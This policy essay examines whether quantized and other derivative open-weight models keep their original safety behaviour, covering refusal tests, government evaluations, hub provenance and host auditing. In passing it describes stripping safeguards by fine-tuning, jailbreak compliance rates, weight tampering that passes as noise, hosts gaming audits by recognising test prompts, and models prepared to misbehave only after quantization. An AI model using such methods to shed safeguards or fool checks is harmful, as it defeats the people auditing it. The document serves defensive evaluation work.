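A worst-case result also becomes outdated as other models improve. Many of the failures in the 2025 hacking tests came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Open-weight models have since become better at long tasks, and in July 2026 one of them, Kimi K3, completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Someone could now distil such a model into gpt-oss, and OpenAI could not have tested that version in 2025. This mainly matters for attackers who need a model that fits on one processor, since those with enough hardware would use Kimi K3 itself. Developers should still date their worst-case results and not rely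 on them indefinitely.

OpenAI also found that gpt-oss was not much more dangerous than open models already available. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those other models for harm, so they probably underestimated what the models could do and overestimated how far gpt-oss exceeded them. This makes the comparison cautious for a single release. But they point out that it is less safe over many releases, because each could add only a little risk to the last until the total reached a dangerous level.

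### Why the ceiling does not protect ordinary users

The harm-tuned model refuses almost nothing by design, so its results can't reveal a loss of refusals in an ordinary build.

A measure from FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, helps separate that loss from the danger a determined attacker poses. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) multiplies a model's accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge by the share of dangerous requests it complies with, and calls the product effective dangerous capability. The safety gap is how much this product rises when somebody removes the model's safeguards. The invented figures below show how quantization could affect it.

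| Invented example | Accuracy | Compliance | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original, safeguards intact | 70% | 10% | 7.0% |
| Quantized, safeguards intact | 68% | 30% | 20.4% |
| Original, safeguards removed | 70% | 95% | 66.5% |
| Quantized, safeguards removed | 68% | 95% | 64.6% |

An attacker who can remove safeguards gains nothing from the quantized copy, as the ceiling argument predicts. But for someone who downloads a model and prompts it without removing its safeguards, the quantized copy is almost three times as dangerous as the original, even though it has slightly less knowledge. A refusal test covers the first two rows of the table, and a worst-case test covers the last two.

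Multiplying accuracy by compliance gives only a rough measure, because the two may not be independent. A model might comply mostly with the requests it answers badly. The accuracy figure also comes from multiple-choice questions, which are easier to score than practical help.

Dombrowski and colleagues removed the safeguards from Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights by fine-tuning them on just 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. They found that the safety gap, the difference in dangerous capabilities between the versions with and without safeguards, widened with model size. Testing only the default version is therefore most misleading for the largest models, whose refusals hide the greatest amount of dangerous knowledge.

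Their toolkit cannot yet remove safeguards from quantized models. A tester can remove the safeguards from a 16-bit version and then quantize it, but would first have to convert a model released only in 4 bits to higher precision.

### What other developers had disclosed

Few developers had published anything comparable to OpenAI's study. Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed the public record in July 2025, just before gpt-oss came out. Meta reported that it had assessed Llama for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but gave neither methods nor results. Alibaba's report on Qwen2.5 included a short safety evaluation, but as far as the reviewers knew, Alibaba had not tried to remove the model's safeguards. They found no safety evaluations from DeepSeek, which has since published some for R1.

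This record covers only what companies have disclosed, and they may have run tests they never described. But undisclosed tests are of little use for a policy on derivatives, because someone who quantizes a model can't rely on the developer's worst-case test without knowing that it was run, on which version, and with what result. An exemption for derivatives should therefore depend on a published worst-case test. Most derivatives in circulation come from models whose developers haven't published one.

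### Official releases at low precision

Other large open-weight models are now released in low precision too. The page for *Kimi K3*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists MXFP4 weights and quantization-aware training, which means training with the rounding applied. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* page lists the model's format as a mixture of 4 and 8 bits. For such models, there is little need to ask whether 16-bit results hold at 4 bits, but a similar question arises when a volunteer rounds the weights further to fit them on a home computer.

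Sometimes a different company makes the official-looking build. NVIDIA, which designs the processors that most of these models run on, converted an August 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Pro to its own 4-bit format, NVFP4. The build's page compares scores on accuracy benchmarks at different precisions. That comparison would reveal a badly damaged file, but not whether the model had become less likely to refuse harmful requests, since quality scores held up in the clearest failures in Kadadekar's audit.

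NVIDIA does set a useful example elsewhere on the same page, in its note on speculative decoding, an optional feature that drafts several words ahead to save time. NVIDIA kept the feature in the build but did not use it during validation, and it tells users to check it on this build before turning it on. A maker of quantized files could do the same for refusals, by stating that nobody has compared the quantized model's refusals with the original's and telling deployers to do so. Such a notice would take little effort, and it would warn users not to assume that the original developer's safety results apply.

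### The versions that governments test

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluates prominent open-weight models after their release and sometimes before it. Its publications have become more specific about which version it tested, though not consistently.

| CAISI publication | Where the model ran | Precision |
|---|---|---|
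| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, announcement, September 2025 | not stated | not stated |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | not stated | not stated |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | cloud processors (H200 and B200) | not stated |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | CAISI's own cloud servers | 8 bits |
| Kimi K3, with the UK, July 2026 | not stated | not stated |

The gaps matter most for results about refusals. In the first of these announcements, CAISI reported that R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, against 8 per cent for American models. A difference that large is unlikely to come from rounding the model's weights. There is a subtler problem with Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI found echoed about 26 per cent of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. Anyone checking whether a quantized copy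 had the same slant would need to know the precision of the version CAISI tested.

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used the developer's recommended settings and checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on a science benchmark. That check can catch a faulty configuration, but readers can't tell from it which format CAISI ran.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the fullest account. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model that was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the 8-bit version instead of the 16-bit one, because Z.ai appeared to serve the 8-bit version to its users. CAISI did not test the model through Z.ai's service or third-party hosts, and warned that results there might differ, especially for security and safeguards. Moonshot has found that results for its own models differ between hosts.

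Choosing the version that people use is sensible and a good principle for any rule on testing. CAISI checked that quantization had not significantly reduced performance by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two capability benchmarks, one in science and one in mathematics. It then used the same 8-bit model for its safeguard tests without reporting a 16-bit comparison. Those results are therefore good evidence about the 8-bit version, but they don't show whether rounding had changed its refusals.

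CAISI's prompt set was too small to settle that anyway. It had 30 malicious requests for testing safeguards against hacking. By the formula for paired tests given earlier, if 30 per cent of the labels changed, 30 prompts could reliably detect only a shift of about 28 percentage points or more. A set that size is enough to rank models with very different safeguards, but not to compare two builds of one model.

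CAISI also did not test a version with its safeguards removed. GLM-5.2 refused most of the malicious hacking requests, but it never refused during ten longer tasks that required it to develop working exploits. CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on misuse, since anyone who hosts the model can remove the refusals. The assessment therefore included neither of the two tests that matter for derivatives, which are measuring the worst case and comparing refusals across builds.

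The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) joined CAISI to test Kimi K3 in July 2026, a few days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. The assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) covers only hacking, and the testers ran a limited set of evaluations because of how the model was hosted. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The model's page lists 4-bit weights, and the testers may well have used that format, though the assessment does not confirm it.

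Small differences in these scores are hard to interpret without such details. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploit development, in CAISI's own assessment and 24 per cent in the joint one. The joint assessment does not explain the change, and a tester might attribute a change of about this size to quantization.

AISI has also measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking. It estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes one of AISI's two methods, a set of 70 tasks ranging from non-technical work to expert level. The shrinking gap makes worst-case tests more urgent, because a release that trails by four months leaves little time to prepare for what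 attackers can do with it.

None of these government publications includes a safety comparison between an original model and a more heavily quantized copy. CAISI already has much of what it would need to make one, because it has downloaded the weights, runs its own servers and has graders for the answers. With a larger set of prompts, it could test the 16-bit, 8-bit and one popular 4-bit version of GLM-5.2, and publish the change in refusals along with the capability scores.

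## Broken quantized files in the Ollama library, and Moonshot's checks on hosts

Government institutes test a few prominent models, but people get quantized models from hubs and hosts, which handle far more versions than any institute could examine. Patodiya found that 7 of 305 files in the official Ollama library did not work. She later established that the five she could trace were exact conversions of the developers' weights. Moonshot AI has found that other companies' deployments of its Kimi models often behave differently from its own.

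Figures on local use are incomplete. The scan that Patodiya cites found more than 320,000 open self-hosted services, of which 155,423 ran Ollama. Another, year-long scan found 152,137 internet addresses exposing Ollama. Both scans leave out computers that accept no connections from the internet, which probably include most laptops.

### Seven files that could not write a simple program

In August 2026, Patodiya downloaded 305 files from 15 families of Ollama models. These were all the files in those families that could follow instructions and write code, had a labelled quantization level and were no larger than 8 gigabytes. Of these, 291 were quantized and 14 were 16-bit.

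Patodiya tested them on HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python exercises in which the model writes a function to match a description and software checks whether it works. For a quick screen, she used 15 exercises that all 23 working builds of Qwen2.5-Coder, Alibaba's programming model, had solved. She flagged a file as suspect if it solved at most 2 of the 15 when high-precision versions of the same model typically solved at least 8. She then ran each suspect file on all 164 exercises and counted it as non-functional if it solved fewer than 10 per cent.

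All seven suspect files (2.3 per cent of the files) failed the full test. Six solved no exercises and the seventh solved 6. Four were builds of Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, two of Llama 3.2 1B and one of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. All seven were among the 48 files that were 2-bit or 3-bit versions of models with at most 4 billion weights, so the failure rate in that group was 14.6 per cent.

None of the seven crashed, so a user would get no error message. One produced a stream of unrelated words. Another wrote a fluent introduction, the function's name and a description of what it should do, but no code.

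Seven is a minimum, because comparing files with their high-precision versions misses a model that fails at every precision. All 12 files of DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, including the 16-bit one, solved 6 or fewer of the 15 exercises. They lack a setting that specifies how to split text into tokens, but other files without that setting work, so Patodiya does not settle on a cause.

### Faithful copies that did not function

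A file can fail because something damaged it during conversion, or because a correct conversion ruined the model. To find out which, Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven files:

1. She downloaded the developer's original weights.
2. She converted and rounded them by the recipe that the failing file's metadata pointed to, which in every case meant no calibration data.
3. She compared the weights in the two files block by block.
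4. She made further builds with calibration data, to see whether that restored the model.

All five rebuilds matched the library files exactly, although for Phi-3.5-mini she first had to copy an older choice of bit widths for some of the blocks. The library had therefore converted the models correctly, and the rounding had broken them. She did not rebuild the two Llama files, because Meta restricts access to the original weights.

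| Library file | Exercises solved, of 164 | Best of Patodiya's calibrated rebuilds | Library's 4-bit version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, Q2_K | 0 | 113 | 132 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, Q3_K_S | 0 | at most 30 | 132 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, Q3_K_M | 0 | 89 | 132 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, Q3_K_L | 0 | 86 | 132 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, Q2_K | 0 | 37 | 74 |

For the Qwen files, only calibration changed. Phi's score rose to 21 with llama.cpp's newer choice of bit widths, then to 37 with calibration. Calibration helps, but the calibrated builds still did worse than the 4-bit versions.

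Nobody could have predicted these failures from the quantization method, because the same uncalibrated method left the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B working at all four levels, solving 13 to 15 of the 15 exercises. Kaya found that the direction of a refusal shift depends on the exact rounding errors, which also suggests caution about predicting a build's behaviour from its label.

The choice of comparison file matters too. In the first version of her study, Patodiya compared the suspect files with another distributor's and concluded that Ollama's conversions were defective. The other distributor's files were calibrated and Ollama's were not, so she had mistaken a difference in recipe for a fault in the conversion. She corrected the diagnosis after rebuilding the files with the same recipe.

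A file with a perfect record of its origin can therefore be useless. If Ollama had published the source model, method and settings for each of the five files, anyone could have verified the record, but the files would still have solved nothing, and a rule that required only provenance would have allowed them all. Such records do help to detect tampering. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) studied whether people can reproduce published GGUF files, and they recommend recording the computing environment so that harmless differences between builds don't look like an attack.

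### What the screen costs and what it misses

Screening a file takes a median of 30 seconds of generation on one consumer graphics processor. At that speed, screening all 305 files would take about two and a half hours, plus download time.

To look for failures the screen had missed, Patodiya gave 49 other exercises to 66 unflagged files, and ran more where the result was unclear. Every file solved at least 17 exercises in total, so none was non-functional. But 66 files are too few to rule out some misses. She drew most of them at random from a group of 223 unflagged files, and the result is statistically compatible with as many as 22 broken files in that group.

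The screen also misses partial damage. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B at Q2_K solved 13 of the 15 screening exercises but only 10 of the other 49, while a 4-bit version solved 28 of those 49.

An ordinary quality score detects this kind of failure well. The five rebuilt files had between 27 and 5,700 times the perplexity of their 16-bit originals, while the 4-bit versions of the same models were within about 5 per cent of the originals. Patodiya suggests checking perplexity first, then running the coding screen, and either calibrating or withholding any file that fails. Ollama's library was still serving the five files unchanged in October, two months after the census.

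### What a refusal screen would need

Patodiya's screen checks whether a build works, not whether it is safe. It contains no harmful requests, so a build that had stopped refusing them could still solve all 15 exercises.

A hub could borrow much of the design. It could choose prompts that the original model reliably refuses, run the build on them with the same software and chat template, and retest any suspect build on new prompts. The template matters because an undamaged file can perform badly without it. Patodiya found that two community builds of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B solved 16 and 18 of the 164 exercises without their proper template, and 98 and 101 with it.

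Fifteen prompts would be far too few to detect weakened safeguards, though. A broken coding model solves almost nothing, whereas a model with weakened safeguards may still refuse most requests. Suppose the original refuses all 15 prompts and the hub flags any build that refuses fewer than 9, the pass mark Patodiya used for coding. A build whose refusal rate had fallen by 44 percentage points, like the worst in Kadadekar's audit, would have a 56 per cent chance of refusing each prompt. The hub would flag that build only about half the time, and one whose rate had fallen by 22 points about 3 per cent of the time.

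Like Kaya's paired test, a useful refusal screen therefore needs hundreds of prompts, including some harmless ones, and the original model's result on each. It also needs a reliable judge, because no program can determine whether a reply is a refusal the way running code shows whether the code works.

Even so, the cost looks manageable. Kadadekar's safety test took roughly an hour per file, so testing 305 files would take about 305 hours and cost about $235 at $0.77 an hour, the rental price of the audit's larger processor. Evaluators could use Kadadekar's index of refusal wording to help decide which files to test first.

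Ollama is well placed to do this for its official library because it converts the models itself and could test each file once, before thousands of people download it. It could also share the results, since copies often circulate under other names. Patodiya found the weights of the broken Phi file in three uploads on Hugging Face, so one test would have covered all four files. A hub could run the same test on files that volunteers upload, but it might not know which original to compare them with.

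### How Moonshot checks other companies' deployments

Customers cannot inspect the model file a host runs, and it may well be quantized. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that several hosts on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies, run open-weight models at 8, 6 or 4 bits.

Moonshot built a set of tests so that customers could compare hosts. The first version, K2 Vendor Verifier, focuses on tool calls, which are a model's requests to use another program, such as a search engine. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, an adaptation for a general testing program, sends 2,000 conversations to the host and records whether the model calls a tool in each. It then compares these decisions with those Moonshot's own service made on the same conversations.

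The main score, F1, combines two shares. Precision, P, is the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made, and recall, R, is the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision of 82.0 per cent and recall of 85.2 per cent give an F1 score of 83.6 per cent. The pass mark is roughly 73 per cent. A second score counts how many calls follow the required format.

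Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the expanded Kimi Vendor Verifier, which has six parts. The first checks that the host applies the required settings, such as temperature. The other five test the model on reading text in images, reasoning about images, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. Moonshot included the mathematics test partly because long answers reveal damage from quantization that short benchmarks miss. The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each.

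Moonshot reports "widespread" differences between other companies' services and its own, and traced many of the early complaints to wrong settings. Its account includes no scores for individual hosts, but the company promises a public leaderboard.

Quantization may have had little to do with some of these differences. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's test of Kimi K2 on vLLM, a program that many hosts use. Moonshot's service made 1,286 valid tool calls, and the vLLM version made 218. The engineer found that vLLM left out the marker for the start of the model's reply, garbled some empty messages and rejected calls with slightly unusual labels. Fixing the prompts raised the count to about 1,000 without any change to the weights.

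Much of the remaining gap came from software that Moonshot had not released with the model. Moonshot's service blocks calls to tools that the user has not offered, and vLLM had no such feature. Comparing refusals with those of a developer's own service could have the same problem, because the service may include a safety filter that the downloadable model lacks. The developer should instead publish reference results for the released weights alone.

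Those weights may already be quantized. Willison, a software developer, notes that Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in a 4-bit format. For that model, Moonshot's test measures how far a host's output differs from that of a 4-bit original, and a host that advertises 4-bit weights may be serving the original weights unchanged.

None of the six parts counts refusals. Moonshot could easily add them because a refusal is a yes-or-no decision, like a tool call, and it could publish its model's decision on each harmful and harmless prompt. Developers are well placed to produce such reference results because they can run the released model as they intended. But Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it gains when competing hosts score badly. Publishing the tests reduces this conflict of interest because hosts and customers can repeat them, though Moonshot has not released its programming test.

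### Detecting a quantized model from its answers

Customers would not need the developer's help if they could recognise a quantized model from its text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early method for this. The tester collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from the host, and as many from a trusted copy of the model. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which the words or characters match. In simplified form, the test computes

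D = (average match within the trusted copy's answers) + (average match within the host's answers) − 2 × (average match between the two)

If answers from the same source match at 20 positions on average, and answers from different sources match at 17, then D = 20 + 20 − (2 × 17) = 6. The tester then shuffles the answers between the two groups many times to see how often chance alone produces a value that large.

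In simulations, the test detected changes such as quantization and watermarking with a median power of 77.4 per cent. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 services offering four Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's weights. One company's Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 did. Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could affect the models' answers.

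Six months later, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, had much less success detecting quantized models. The equality test detected smaller models rounded to 8 bits less than 20 per cent of the time, and usually about 5 per cent, which is its false-alarm rate. This is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' result, which included 8-bit models. Programs trained to tell the 8-bit models' text from the originals' did no better than guessing, and benchmark scores barely changed. Quantization was easier to detect in larger models, but a host could defeat the test by using the quantized version for only a fifth of requests.

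Differences in software can also cause false alarms. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own copy of the model, always taking the most likely word, and the outputs never matched exactly.

Newer tests are more sensitive but still limited. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) report better detection than earlier methods, including for quantized models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that detecting a 4-bit substitute depends on the model and the prompts. In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues at Tencent (2026) say that text alone cannot reveal which component changed or the quantization level. They also warn that a dishonest host could recognise known test prompts and use the full model only for those, a risk that also applies to Moonshot's published prompts.

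An undetected 8-bit copy may matter little for safety, since refusal rates hardly changed at 8 bits in Kaya's study. A detected difference doesn't establish a safety problem, so someone still has to send the host harmful and harmless requests and compare its refusals with the original model's.

Quantization is much easier to detect if the host reveals more than text. *IMMACULATE* (2026) compared a model's word probabilities with those of a full-precision reference. For a Llama 3 model, the two differed by more than 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in 0.017 per cent of comparisons at the normal 16 bits and 1.7 per cent at 8 bits. Hosts can also run models inside trusted hardware, which certifies the software and weights in use. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced total output by under 3 per cent with 64 simultaneous requests, but by 15 per cent with one.

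Both methods need the host's cooperation. Only the host knows for certain which file it runs and with which settings, so it should disclose them and run the developer's refusal test on its own service. Outside testers can then repeat that test without warning, using prompts the host has not seen.

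## Hugging Face and the record of where a model came from

To test whether a derivative has stopped refusing requests that its parent model refused, a tester has to know which model the parent is. On Hugging Face, the largest hub, uploaders supply that information and the company does not verify it. Most models there have no documented parent. Researchers can often identify a missing parent by comparing weights, and they can sometimes prove that a quantized file came from a particular original, but neither method shows how the derivative behaves.

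### How a model gets its place in the tree

Most models on Hugging Face have a model card, a page where the uploader describes the model. Structured text at the top of the card can include a field called base_model, where the uploader names the parent model. Hugging Face turns this entry into a tag that also labels the new model as fine-tuned, quantized, merged or an adapter, which is a small file of extra weights loaded with the original model. The tags form a model tree, which links each model to its declared ancestors and descendants.

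*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these tags to map 1.86 million models into family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1 has one of the smaller trees, with 146 derivatives. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, 5 by fine-tuning and 13 by quantization. Only two of the 18 had descendants, and both were fine-tuned. Quantized models rarely have descendants anywhere on the hub, so a fault in one is unlikely to spread far. Fine-tuned models have descendants more often, and some trees are nearly 40 generations deep.

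None of the four relations records a distilled model's teacher. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) treats distillation as covered by the fine-tuning tag. Under that tag, the record for DeepSeek's distilled Llama model would name Meta's Llama but not R1, whose answers it was trained on.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) points out that the field is also optional and that nobody checks it. Hugging Face once asked volunteers to fill in missing entries by hand.

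### How many models name a parent

Bin Adil and Aamir report that more than 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face had no documented parent when Horwitz and colleagues mapped the hub in 2025. Horwitz's team had to inspect the largest model families by hand to fill in missing entries. The hub has since grown to more than 3 million models.

Some models without a documented parent are originals rather than undeclared derivatives, so the declarations alone don't show what share of the hub's models are derivatives.

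Other parts of a model's page can fill some of the gaps. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) combined several metadata fields, because any one of them could be incomplete. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested a simple program that looks for model names in the text of the model card. With the base_model field removed, the program found the right parent for 54.3 per cent of 2,055 parent–child links, mostly fine-tunes. It would probably do worse on models whose uploaders never declared a parent, since those uploaders may also have written less about the model.

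### What changes from parent to child

Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 parent–child pairs and found that the child's licence differed from the parent's in 15 per cent of them. Most of the changes were from a restrictive licence to a permissive one. For example, Google's Gemma licence restricts how people use the model and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. When derivatives of Gemma had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such restrictions on use.

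A developer could use its licence to require anyone who publishes a derivative to retest it. Going by these figures, most declared derivatives would keep the licence's name but might not keep its terms. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked 4,077 models labelled with common permissive licences and found that 95.8 per cent did not include the licence text. Of the applications built on models that did include their licence and copyright notice, only 5.75 per cent preserved the notice.

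A parent's model card is also about twice as long as its child's on average, and about 30 per cent of derivatives have cards that contain a phrase such as "automatically generated". Laufer and colleagues measured only length here, so these figures do not show how often safety results disappear. But declared derivatives nearly always have a card, so the hub could copy the parent's safety results into it, with a note that they apply to a different file.

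### Finding a parent from the weights

Fine-tuning and rounding usually change each weight only slightly, so a derivative's weights remain very close to its parent's. A common measure of this is cosine similarity. For two lists of weights, a and b, it is

Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² × Σbᵢ²)

Identical lists score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. The four weights in the earlier rounding example score 0.9997 against their rounded versions.

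Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that compares samples of the weights, so it doesn't need to download the whole model. For a 4-bit build of Mistral 7B, it read 149 megabytes of a 4.4-gigabyte file. The build's similarity score was 0.998 with the original model and 0.003 with an unrelated model that has the same layout.

They tested the tool on 15 models whose publishers had documented the parent, comparing each with eight candidate parents. It identified the right parent in all 13 cases where the parent was among the candidates, and made no false matches in the other 107 pairs. With so few cases, the tool could still miss as many as one parent in five and make false matches in almost 3 per cent of pairs where the candidate is not the parent. It is good enough to suggest a parent and ask the uploader to confirm it, but too uncertain to accuse uploaders automatically on a hub with 3 million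 models.

A dispute in July 2025 showed how easily people can misread a similarity score. An anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between measurements of a Huawei model and one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen. The number was hard to interpret until people compared it with the 0.3 to 0.7 typical of unrelated models. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore print the range for unrelated models beside every score, and their tool doesn't name a parent when the evidence is unclear.

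The tool can also recover the recipe of a merge. In the earlier two-weight example, the base model was (1.0, 2.0) and the average of the safety and medical models was (1.1, 2.3). The difference between the average and the base is (0.1, 0.3), which must be a mixture of the two task vectors:

(0.1, 0.3) = a × (0.4, 0) + b × (−0.2, 0.6)

The second weight gives b = 0.5, and the first then gives a = 0.5, so the merge is half of each model. Real merges need an approximate fit over many more weights. For one merge with a published recipe, the tool's estimates were within 0.011 of the true proportions. Someone retesting a merged model could use the tool to identify the source models to compare it with.

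*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* checks its results against the parent models that uploaders declared, so a false declaration would distort its measured error rates. Bin Adil and Aamir avoided this problem by relying on the publishers' own documentation. Their tool can still miss a model's origin if someone has deliberately disguised its weights, or if the model was distilled, because distillation copies none of the teacher's weights.

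Testers can investigate the origin of a distilled model, or of a hosted model whose weights they cannot inspect, by comparing answers. They give the same prompts to the unknown model and to each candidate, and look for closer agreement than unrelated models would show. This may identify a model's family but is much less useful for identifying the build, because the equality test that Cai and colleagues tried rarely detected 8-bit copies of smaller models.

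### Rebuilding a quantized file exactly

A high similarity score shows that two files are related, but it does not rule out tampering with a few weights. To rule that out, someone has to repeat the quantization and get exactly the same file, as Patodiya did with five files from Ollama's library. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* examined whether others could do this for the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face.

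| Information needed for an exact rebuild | Repositories that provide it, of 198 |
|---|---:|
| Original weights and any calibration statistics | 148 |
| Version of llama.cpp, on the model card | 19 |
| Compiler and type of processor used for the rounding | 0 |

The first figure is an upper estimate because, for a fine-tuned model, it may count the parent's weights instead. The last row is zero partly because the GGUF format has no field for those details. The details matter because small differences in arithmetic can change the file. When Liu and Tsai quantized the same weights on an Apple computer and a Linux PC, the files differed in three of the four formats they tried. One compiler setting removed the differences and changed perplexity by only 0.06 per cent.

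They then tried to rebuild eight files by one publisher, who had disclosed more than most. Using only the information on the model cards, they reproduced one file exactly. Seven matched on a PC once they added two missing details, the compiler setting and the precision of each part of the model. The label "Q4_K_M" didn't show the second detail, because some files with that label stored certain parts at 5, 6, 8 or 32 bits.

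Liu and Tsai also could not exactly reproduce the calibration statistics published for one of the models. When they ran the publisher's own calibration text through the model again, none of the 186 entries matched. Using the recomputed statistics changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. A quantizer who wants others to verify a file therefore has to publish the statistics as well as the text.

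If someone repeats the rounding and gets exactly the same weights, that is strong evidence that nobody tampered with them during rounding. A mismatch is hard to interpret without knowing how the original quantizer's software was set up. Accepting a near match would be risky, since in one test tampering with up to about 0.2 per cent of the weights could pass for ordinary differences between computers. With a much smaller set of targeted changes, Liu and Tsai made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

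### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets users check that a file has not changed since a particular publisher signed it. Developers usually sign the original weights, but most people who run models at home use a quantized file from somebody else. The quantizer can sign that file too, but the signature shows only who published it, not whether they tampered with the weights before signing.

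Some organisations are also developing machine-readable lists of a model's components, such as CycloneDX's ML-BOM. A draft internet standard would record hashes of the source weights, the quantized file and the quantization tool. None of the specifications that *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* examined requires the exact calibration statistics or enough detail to recreate the build. Liu and Tsai propose that quantizers sign a list of everything that went into a file. Independent rebuilders could then check it and publish their results in a public log.

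Hashes would be especially useful for safety testing. If a tester published a model file's hash with its refusal score, users could check in seconds whether the score applied to their own file. Publishing the hash would also make it harder to attach a derivative's safety card to the wrong build.

Signatures and component lists can't show how a model behaves. The five broken Ollama files passed Patodiya's exact comparison, and a build that refused less often because of ordinary rounding would pass it too. A model whose developer had prepared it to misbehave only after quantization would also pass, because nobody would have tampered with the rounding itself.

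### Models that people altered on purpose

Hugging Face also hosts thousands of models whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards. In May 2026, NPR reported more than 6,000 made with one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024 (*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, carried by WXXI News). Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported more than 6,500 for July, based on three common labels for such models.

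That is only about 0.2 per cent of the models on the hub, but people download them often. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. The Irish Times reprinted the story as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*.

Retesting would not stop the people who make or seek out these models, because they want a low refusal rate. One uploader advertised that a version of GLM-5.3 refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests, according to the Taiwanese news report *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). Taking such models down would also have a limited effect, because people can quickly make their own. Financial Times reporters made an altered copy of Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes.

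The developer's worst-case test is more useful against this threat because it measures what the model can do once its refusals have been removed. Anthropic ran such tests on GLM-5.3. According to 何, the model wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts, and with its safeguards removed it complied with every harmful request in the tests.

Somebody who downloads an ordinary 4-bit copy, by contrast, expects it to refuse what the original refuses, and a retest can show whether it does. A retest can also protect people who download an altered model by mistake. A quantized copy of an altered model may have a new name and a short model card, and its weights may be so similar to those of the developer's model that a weight comparison would match the two. A refusal test would reveal the difference immediately.

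The evidence that people misuse these models is mostly anecdotal, because the models run on people's own computers, where nobody can monitor them. Security researchers also use them to study attacks, and WXXI News quotes a terrorism researcher who says police could use them to simulate attacks. A hub that removed every model with a low refusal rate would therefore cut off some defensive work, while publishing the refusal rates would warn ordinary users and leave the models available.

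### The hub's rules and its new owner

According to 何, Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to damage computer systems, gain unauthorised access or produce malicious code. It is less clear whether the ban covers a general-purpose model that simply doesn't refuse. In October 2026, the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. Other models from the same uploader stayed up, including the one with the 7.5 per cent refusal rate.

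The company has been inconsistent about image tools too. Its policy forbids sexual content made without consent, yet Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported in June 2026 that the hub still hosted many tools for making it, even though the company had removed some after earlier investigations. The non-profit AI Forensics audited image-editing apps on the hub and found that only 3 per cent checked their output, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. If a law required hubs to screen derivatives, regulators would need to check compliance themselves, because Hugging Face's written policy has not been enough.

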